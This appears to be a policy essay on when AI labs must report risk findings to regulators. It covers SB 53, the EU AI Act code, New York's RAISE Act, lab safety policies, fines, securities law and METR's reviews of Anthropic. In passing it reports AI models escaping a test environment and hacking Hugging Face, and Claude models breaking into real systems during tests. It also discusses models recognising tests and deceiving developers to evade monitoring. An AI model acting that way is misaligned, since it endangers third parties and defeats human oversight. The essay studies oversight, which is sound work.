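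Repeating the test hardly helps, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. After three clean results, the correct probability that the model is dangerous is still about 11%. A regulator that treated the runs as independent and assumed the model had not recognised the test would put it at about 0.03%. Frequent interim reports based on the same kind of test could therefore make a regulator steadily more confident while providing almost no new information.

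### When commitment gains value and when it stops mattering

A lab that values delay has more to gain from binding itself when interim reports cannot remove the regulator's surplus. This may happen because early tests are too weak or because the danger changes while the regulator waits, especially if the lab's interests are far from the regulator's. A lab that wants early approval may also value commitment, but as a way to stop disclosing information. Orlov and colleagues find that, for some values of their model's parameters, a company that wants early approval and can commit would release only imprecise information at the start and then nothing more.

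Commitment is also more valuable when a lab can hide tests or report results falsely, but the lab would have to commit to disclosing every test and reporting each result truthfully, not just to a schedule of dates. Without credible reports, the anti-revelation principle does not apply, because nothing the lab sends can change the regulator's belief as the plan requires.

If the regulator can freely reverse its decisions, the principle is irrelevant for a different reason. Promises of future information no longer affect what the regulator does today, so the lab has no commitment gap to close. If tests miss the danger and nobody knows, neither interim reports nor a binding schedule will correct the regulator's belief. A lab could meet every deadline and report every result honestly, and the regulator would still put a 12% danger at 3%.

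## What laws and company policies require labs to report, and when

The nearest thing in American law to a disclosure schedule is one sentence in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule". The developer specifies any alternative schedule and communicates it to the office in writing, "with written updates, as appropriate".

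The terms in that sentence have narrow definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

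### Who sets the date in California

The lab picks the schedule, and the office does not have to approve it. The law sets no maximum interval between summaries and no notice period for changes. The only limit is that the schedule must be "reasonable". A lab might have to defend a move from quarterly to yearly summaries in court, but probably not a two-week delay to one summary.

The phrase about written updates could mean that the lab should tell the office when it changes the schedule, in which case a letter is enough to move a date, or that the lab should send new findings between summaries. On either reading, the lab decides when an update is appropriate. SB 53 therefore does little to commit a lab to a future schedule, though it does more than a schedule the lab could rewrite without limit, because the default is three months and the lab needs a defensible reason to depart from it.

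Even if a lab sends a summary every three months, the office may not hear of an assessment finished the day after a summary for almost three months. If assessments finish at random times, the average wait is about six weeks. In June 2026, the launch of Fable 5, its suspension and the lifting of the restrictions all happened within 21 days, so all three could have fallen between two summaries.

A lab also has to summarise only the assessments it makes. The duty to make them comes from a separate provision, which requires a large developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use. A lab that commits in its framework to quarterly assessments will have a new one to summarise each quarter, but a lab that commits to a new assessment only when it thinks its models have changed enough could go a quarter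 with nothing to summarise.

### What a summary must contain

SB 53 does not specify what the internal-use summary must contain. For the public report that accompanies a release, the law separately lists the lab's risk assessments, "the results of those assessments" and the involvement of outside evaluators. A summary of an assessment would normally include its result, but a lab that wanted to be vague could cite this difference to justify leaving the result out. The California Assembly's analysis similarly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for its public disclosures.

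Two other clauses limit vagueness. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The law lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but does not extend that permission to the summaries they send confidentially. A lab could not tell the office that its internal models posed no catastrophic risk if its own assessment had found one, but it might still be able to send only two paragraphs on the process it had followed.

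### What the office does with it

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives the summaries through a secure online portal. Labs and the public can also use the portal to report safety incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal and reproduces the schedule clause, but does not show how many summaries have arrived, which labs sent them or at what intervals.

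The public may not get those figures later either. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may read them. From 1 January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but SB 53 does not require that report to cover the internal-use summaries. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a lab reports every three months or has chosen another interval.

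Cal OES also has limited powers. SB 53 requires it to review labs' incident reports and allows it to pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The law does not require it to review the internal-use summaries or expressly permit it to pass them on. It also cannot order a lab to stop using a model. Unlike the agent in the theorem, Cal OES has almost no action to choose, so a lab has little reason to design its summaries to keep the office waiting.

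That could change under proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which are not yet law and would give the state power to order an emergency shutdown. The proposals followed a September order that, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), revived parts of a bill Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom has already signed two related laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and one creating a state register of AI auditors.

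### Reports at release and after an incident

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer may put all this in the system card it would have published anyway. Developers below the revenue threshold need publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

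The lab must publish the report by the time it releases the model, but it can publish both at once, which leaves nobody time to act on the report before release. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, so neither internal use nor access for outside evaluators triggers the report. The lab also has some say over which modified versions require a new report, because its own framework must describe how it decides that a change is substantial enough.

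Incidents have stricter deadlines. A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend the report as it learns more, so the first report can be brief and further detail is mostly up to the developer.

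Both deadlines run from discovery. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January 2026 incident described earlier, so the 15-day clock could not have started during that time even if the incident had qualified. It probably did not qualify, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The definition covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, but the model must deceive its developer in order to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

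The definition had its first large test in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI made the incident public itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. This gap matters more for interim disclosure than the length of the deadline, because the deadline applies only to events that a lab has a duty to report.

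Ziosi and colleagues list several decisions California still has to make in applying the law, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort the incident information it receives. The office may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. Some of the dates in SB 53 could therefore change without an amendment.

### The European Union's code

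The European Union's AI Act requires labs to report far more. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet that condition. The notice can come due during training, which makes it one of the earliest that any law requires. But it concerns the amount of training computation and gives little information about whether the model is dangerous.

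The Act sets few other dates. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep documentation for the Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the detail, and providers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta declined. A provider that has not signed must still meet the Act's requirements, but can argue for another way of doing so.

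Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report must explain why the signatory considers the remaining risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include the results of the signatory's evaluations, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from independent outside evaluators. A signatory could hardly meet these requirements by reporting only that testing continues. The random samples also make it somewhat harder to describe a poor test as a good one, since the AI Office can see what the model was asked and how it answered.

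Under the code, a provider may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The interim report must justify going ahead and describe any material changes to the risks. This resembles the interim report in the worked example, except that the code limits the delay, so the lab cannot keep extending it, and the model may already be on sale while the AI Office waits.

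After release, a signatory must update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is about to replace the old one. This six-month duty is the closest of any in force to a binding schedule of informative reports. Its main limit is that it begins only once the model is on the market.

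The deadlines for a first report of a serious incident depend on the harm:

| Kind of incident | First report due after the provider learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

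Until an incident is resolved, the provider must send a further report at least every four weeks, and it must send a final one within 60 days of the resolution. A hack like the one on Hugging Face fits the second row better than it fits anything in California's definition, although it is less clear how far the European duties apply to models not yet on the market.

Martino Lena doubts that the code's content requirements achieve much. The code names the stages of development at which a provider must disclose information, but leaves the provider to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Even where the code demands a justification, such as for the level of risk the provider accepts, the provider decides how much to justify. A lab can therefore comply while disclosing little, or choose to disclose a great deal. This criticism is fair, but a required justification with evaluation results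 attached still gives the AI Office much more to question than California's unspecified summary gives Cal OES.

The AI Office can also request information, using the enforcement powers that took effect in August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can set the date by which a provider must hand over documents and information, so a report may be due because the regulator asked for it. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, including through direct technical access, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a risk or, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office is therefore much closer than Cal OES to the theorem's agent, although it is not limited to the information the lab offers.

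### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

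The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A lab with an ambiguous case can therefore delay its report by taking longer to decide. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery could expire before a 72-hour deadline that starts when an internal investigation ends.

Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states together because their laws all combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A lab that operates nationally will probably write one set of documents to satisfy all three laws, so the earliest deadline and the most extensive content requirement may matter more than the differences between the laws.

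### The federal position in the United States

No federal law generally requires a lab to report dangerous behaviour by a model. Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to make it public unless the incident involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or otherwise triggers a law specific to its industry.

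The most precise of these triggers is a Securities and Exchange Commission rule meant to protect shareholders. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, and must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. A model's attempt to hack an outside system might cost its developer little and so never become material, even if it revealed a lot about the model. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, which discourages false reports but does not require a lab to report anything.

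In September 2026 the Senate was considering bills that would go further. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if no harm followed. Another would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that a company was taking reasonable precautions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed that labs tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

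The executive branch has relied on agreements. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements to give the Commerce Department's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Executive Order 14409 added the classified assessment of hacking abilities described earlier. Both arrangements are voluntary, and both give officials a model to test rather than a report. Officials learn what their own tests can show in the time they have, but they see a lab's earlier results, including those from training and internal use, only if the lab chooses to share them.

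A federal agreement could reduce what a lab must tell a state. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing contract required a lab to keep certain findings secret, the lab might be able to leave them out of its summary for California. A general confidentiality clause that allows disclosures required by law would probably not create a strict conflict.

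On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the audits are to be independent and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". An independent audit could produce the evidence a regulator needs, but the lab's directors may be the only people who see it.

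Trump signed an executive order on the same day. It requires agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal documents on the same subject may therefore use different terms depending on their date.

### Britain and the Paris Call

British testing is also voluntary. AISI examines models that labs agree to provide, and a lab that declines breaks no law, as Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI prior access showed. Labs have no deadline for giving AISI a model, and there is no minimum testing period. A lab therefore controls whether and when the government learns anything, but if it cooperates, it gives up some control over what the government learns, because AISI can design its own tests.

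At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading labs made the broadest written promise behind these arrangements. They agreed to publish how they manage severe risks and to share more detailed information with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". That phrase has the same weakness as the promise to report "when appropriate" discussed earlier.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. An alert about a serious incident would be informative, but without a deadline, a signatory could send it after the decision it should have influenced.

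### What the labs promise in their own policies

Anthropic is the lab whose policy sets a regular reporting schedule. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, the company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports are meant to explain how the models' abilities, the threats they might create and the company's safeguards fit together, and to judge the overall risk. They can also cover models that have not triggered any release report, as the August report did with Model 2.

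Under this interval, a lab could publish reassuring findings after three months or hold awkward ones until the sixth, and still be on time. A reader who knew this would treat a missing report as mildly bad news after the third month and considerably worse news by the sixth. The policy also gives regulators no special right to see what Anthropic has redacted.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to publishing information about its safety testing with major releases. This includes the scope of the testing, the results for each category of dangerous capability it tracks and its reasons for deploying the model. The framework sets no interval for publishing information about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The July breach came from such models, and Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules as a result.

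Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Of the three policies, only this one singles out bad results for reporting to governments, so hearing nothing would be reassuring if a regulator could rely on it. A regulator should not take much comfort from silence, however, because the company judges whether the risk is unmitigated and material, sets no deadline for the report and only "aims" to send it.

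SB 53 can make some of these promises enforceable, because a large developer may face a penalty for failing to comply with its own published framework. But the developer may change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for California and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so the state probably could not enforce the three-to-six-month interval. Outsiders would also have trouble detecting many breaches, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues.

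### Binding dates and informative reports

In the table below, a date is binding if the lab cannot move it without breaching an enforceable duty. A duty requires an informative report if a lab with bad results could not comply by sending the same text as a lab with good results. The European duties best meet both tests, but they mostly begin at release. California's summaries cover the earlier period, when a lab is using a model that nobody outside the lab has seen, but the lab can change the date and may be able to include little detail.

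| Duty or promise | When the report is due | Is the date binding? | Must the report be informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: internal-use summaries | Every three months or on the lab's own reasonable schedule | Weakly, since the lab chooses the schedule and can change it | Weakly: no required contents, but nothing misleading |
| California: transparency report | At or before release | Yes, but the lab chooses the release date | Yes, in summary form |
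| California: incident report | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Yes | Yes, though briefly and for few kinds of incident |
| New York: incident report, from 2027 | 72 hours from the lab's determination | Yes, but the lab influences the start | Yes |
| EU code: Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Yes for signatories | Yes, with results, samples and reasons |
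| EU code: updated Model Report | At least every six months for the most capable models on sale | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Yes |
| EU code: incident reports | 2 to 15 days, then every four weeks until resolved | Yes for signatories | Yes |
| EU AI Act: Commission's request for information | On the date the Commission sets | Yes | Yes, as far as the Commission's questions require |
| US securities rules: cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company finds it material | Yes, for public companies | Yes, about the effect on investors |
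| US federal testing before release | Up to 30 days' access under the 2026 order | No | No report required; officials run their own tests |
| UK testing by AISI | When the lab agrees | No | No report required; AISI runs its own tests |
| Paris Call: incident alerts | No deadline | No | Yes, if a signatory sends one |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Every three to six months | By company policy only | Yes, by company policy, with redactions |
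| OpenAI: published test results | At major releases | By company policy, apart from the legal duties at release | Yes, by company policy |
| Google DeepMind: notice to governments | When a model poses an unmitigated and material risk | No | Yes, if the company sends one |

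## What can hold a lab to a schedule, and how well it has worked

A lab that would rather miss a date will meet it only if the expected penalty exceeds the lab's gain from missing it. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the lab will incur it. In the worked example, an enforcer needed a penalty above 0.41 to secure full disclosure at date 1. If it caught only half of all breaches, it would need a penalty above 0.82.

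### Fines

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Even for a lab that barely passes the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold, that is less than 18 hours' revenue. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model much more, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose this fine for breaching the Act's main duties or for failing to answer a request for information.

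Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year and would gain $100 million by holding back a bad result for a month. The lab would come out ahead by breaching SB 53 even if it were certain to pay the $1 million maximum for one violation. It would still come out ahead if a court counted each of the 30 days as a separate violation, for a total of $30 million. The European maximum would be $600 million, so the lab would do better to report on time if it thought the chance of paying that was above one in six.

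The enforcement record is short. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026, and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. After the hack of Hugging Face in July, California officials concluded the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, so they could not penalize anyone for failing to report it.

Keeping a model off the market can cost a lab more than a fine would. The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 18 days. A lab that expected a suspension whenever a report was late would have a strong reason to report on time. But the June order was about a suspected way around the safeguards, and no government yet routinely suspends models over paperwork.

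### Promises to the public

A voluntary promise can become enforceable through consumer-protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if the company did not mean to deceive them. Merken and Scarcella explain that this could cover a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. A lab would risk FTC action if it publicly advertised a promise of safety results before every release and then released a model without them. The risk would be much lower for a lab that promised interim results to a regulator in private, because no consumer would have relied on the promise.

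The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead it seeks an order, and a company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order about its privacy promises. The FTC's privacy orders often require outside assessments every two years for 20 years. A lab that broke a voluntary schedule could therefore be placed under an order that requires regular outside assessments.

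The FTC's current inquiry will test how far this reaches. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, amid growing scrutiny of incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) broke the news of formal demands to both companies. The agency confirmed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the original story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials makes sense if the FTC is considering a deception case, because it would have to compare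 what a company claimed with what the company knew. The agency also planned to make executives testify.

States can investigate too. In June, days after OpenAI filed to go public, several states opened a joint inquiry into whether the company had harmed its users (Condon 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

These cases move slowly compared with AI development. In 2023 the FTC began investigating whether ChatGPT broke consumer-protection law, and Claims Journal (2025) described that investigation as still open more than two years later. A ruling on that timescale would come too late to help a regulator that needed an interim result by a scheduled date. The demands for documents are quicker, and could give officials evidence beyond what a schedule required the lab to send.

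Consumer law also gives labs a reason to promise less. A lab is liable for making a false claim about its reporting but not for making no claim, and a vague claim is hard to prove false. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. She worries that people are discussing audits of labs before there is an agreed method for measuring the danger.

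### Outside evaluators

An evaluator such as METR cannot fine a lab, but it can expose a breach so that regulators, customers and the lab's own staff may respond. Its usefulness depends on what the lab lets it see and publish, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much both can vary.

Anthropic gave METR its draft sabotage risk report with and without redactions, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. In early 2026 METR examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

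In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Much of Anthropic's case rested on a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary of the results had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do the work in question. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response, and published a second review covering the expected changes.

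The review of 20 October reached a similar verdict about misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator that read only the verdict would not learn that it could stop being true with the next, more capable model.

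By then METR was also carrying out a much deeper investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held around 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

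Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

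METR could at least reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. Readers therefore know that such evidence exists, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it. A legislature could go further and demand the missing material. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

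The deeper access also showed how a public report can be less informative than the private version. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the speed-up might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to a doubling. METR's own correction came on 5 November, almost four months after the 15 July date of the models it concerned.

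Evaluators also depend on labs for access. Halfway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny notes METR's concern that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

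Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too socially close to the labs to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss those supervisors.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). This improves on the terms of the October review, under which Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether. But November's assessment shows that a lab without a veto can still withhold most of the important evidence if it keeps the right to redact.

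Outside review can also help a lab find incidents it has overlooked. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and disclosed three on 30 July 2026. That search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found only through its work for METR. With only a deadline to meet, Anthropic would have reported three incidents on time and believed the list was complete.

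### Promises to investors

Selling shares to the public exposes a lab to much larger liability than the state laws do. The registration statement for a share sale must not misstate a material fact or omit one needed to keep it from misleading investors. If it does, buyers can sue the company for their losses, even if the company was careful. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, raising about $81 billion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). If the filing had left out safety information that it should have included, and the shares fell to 20% below the sale price when that information came out, buyers could claim up to about $16 billion, or 16,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

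A statement such as "we believe the risk is low" is an opinion, which is harder to attack than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. A lab that called its risk low in a filing, while knowing that its evaluators thought its methods inadequate, might also have to disclose their view.

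Anthropic's filing is a suggestive case. Its policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates the company's own research. On 5 November METR called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and Cotra read the accompanying assessment as showing that "dramatic acceleration" had arrived. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the registration document for the sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

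Fear of securities lawsuits may have encouraged that disclosure, but METR's publication five days earlier could have prompted it on its own. Securities law and outside evaluation probably work better together, because an evaluator's published doubts make it much harder for a company to argue later that it had nothing more to tell investors.

Securities law protects investors rather than the public. It does not require a company to submit a safety evaluation by a particular date, and investors who have lost no money have nothing to claim. But a listed company must file periodic reports by deadlines it cannot choose, and must keep its account of material risks up to date. Those reporting deadlines may be the firmest that a newly listed lab faces.

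### Reputation and employees

Public criticism can bring a quick response from a lab that values its reputation. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, listed the letter among nine complaints about the company. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better, and also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53.

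Reputation seems to work less well when the public cannot easily judge a breach. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gave companies an average of only a little over half the available marks. A lab with a good overall record may also be able to miss a report without much harm to its reputation, since most customers will never hear of it.

Employees know about delays that outsiders cannot see. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Staff in other roles would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Neither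 law gives much help to an employee who knows the lab is late with a purely voluntary report, because such a delay breaks no law.

Labs can make it expensive for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

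### Late reports and rewritten policies

In 2023 and 2024, the large labs promised governments that they would publish information about the safety of their models. The table lists some later cases in which labs departed from those promises or from what readers could reasonably have expected.

| Date | What happened | The lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its model card about three weeks later | The first release was "experimental" |
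| April 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The company needed to respond to changes in the overall risk |
| May 2025 | xAI missed its own three-month deadline for a finished safety framework, which it published in August | None when the deadline passed |
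| July 2025 | xAI released Grok 4 and published its model card in August | An adviser replied that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not show that risks were acceptable | The policy needed flexibility |

Google and OpenAI defended their delays by arguing that their promises did not cover the models in question. Any duty that depends on words such as "significant" or "frontier" is open to this argument. An outsider could easily check when Google released its model and when it published the model card, but not whether Google was right to call the model an experiment when anyone could use it. xAI had no room for such an argument when it missed a deadline it had set itself, yet it faced no obvious consequences.

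Delays of three to six weeks matter because they cover the period in which a regulator would be deciding whether to act on a new release.

Anthropic's Risk Reports have a better record. The second appeared on 14 August 2026, roughly six months after the first and near the outer limit of the interval the company had promised. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off, and that it viewed its safety less favourably than it had in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A lab can therefore disclose unfavourable results on a schedule that nobody could force it to keep.

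The same report lists Anthropic's policy changes since February. The company had changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, the dates each report should cover, the scope of redactions, and how it governs and reviews the reports. Some of these changes may be improvements, and a lab that learns something new about its models should be able to revise a poor threshold. But the changes make one report hard to compare with the next. A reader who sees that a model is below a threshold in August must check whether the model or the threshold has changed.

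Calvin also complains that Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both that framework and the February revision as necessary for flexibility. This defence has some merit, since no policy written in 2023 could foresee the models of 2026, but a company that keeps the flexibility to rewrite its promises has not bound itself to them.

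### The model that Britain did not test

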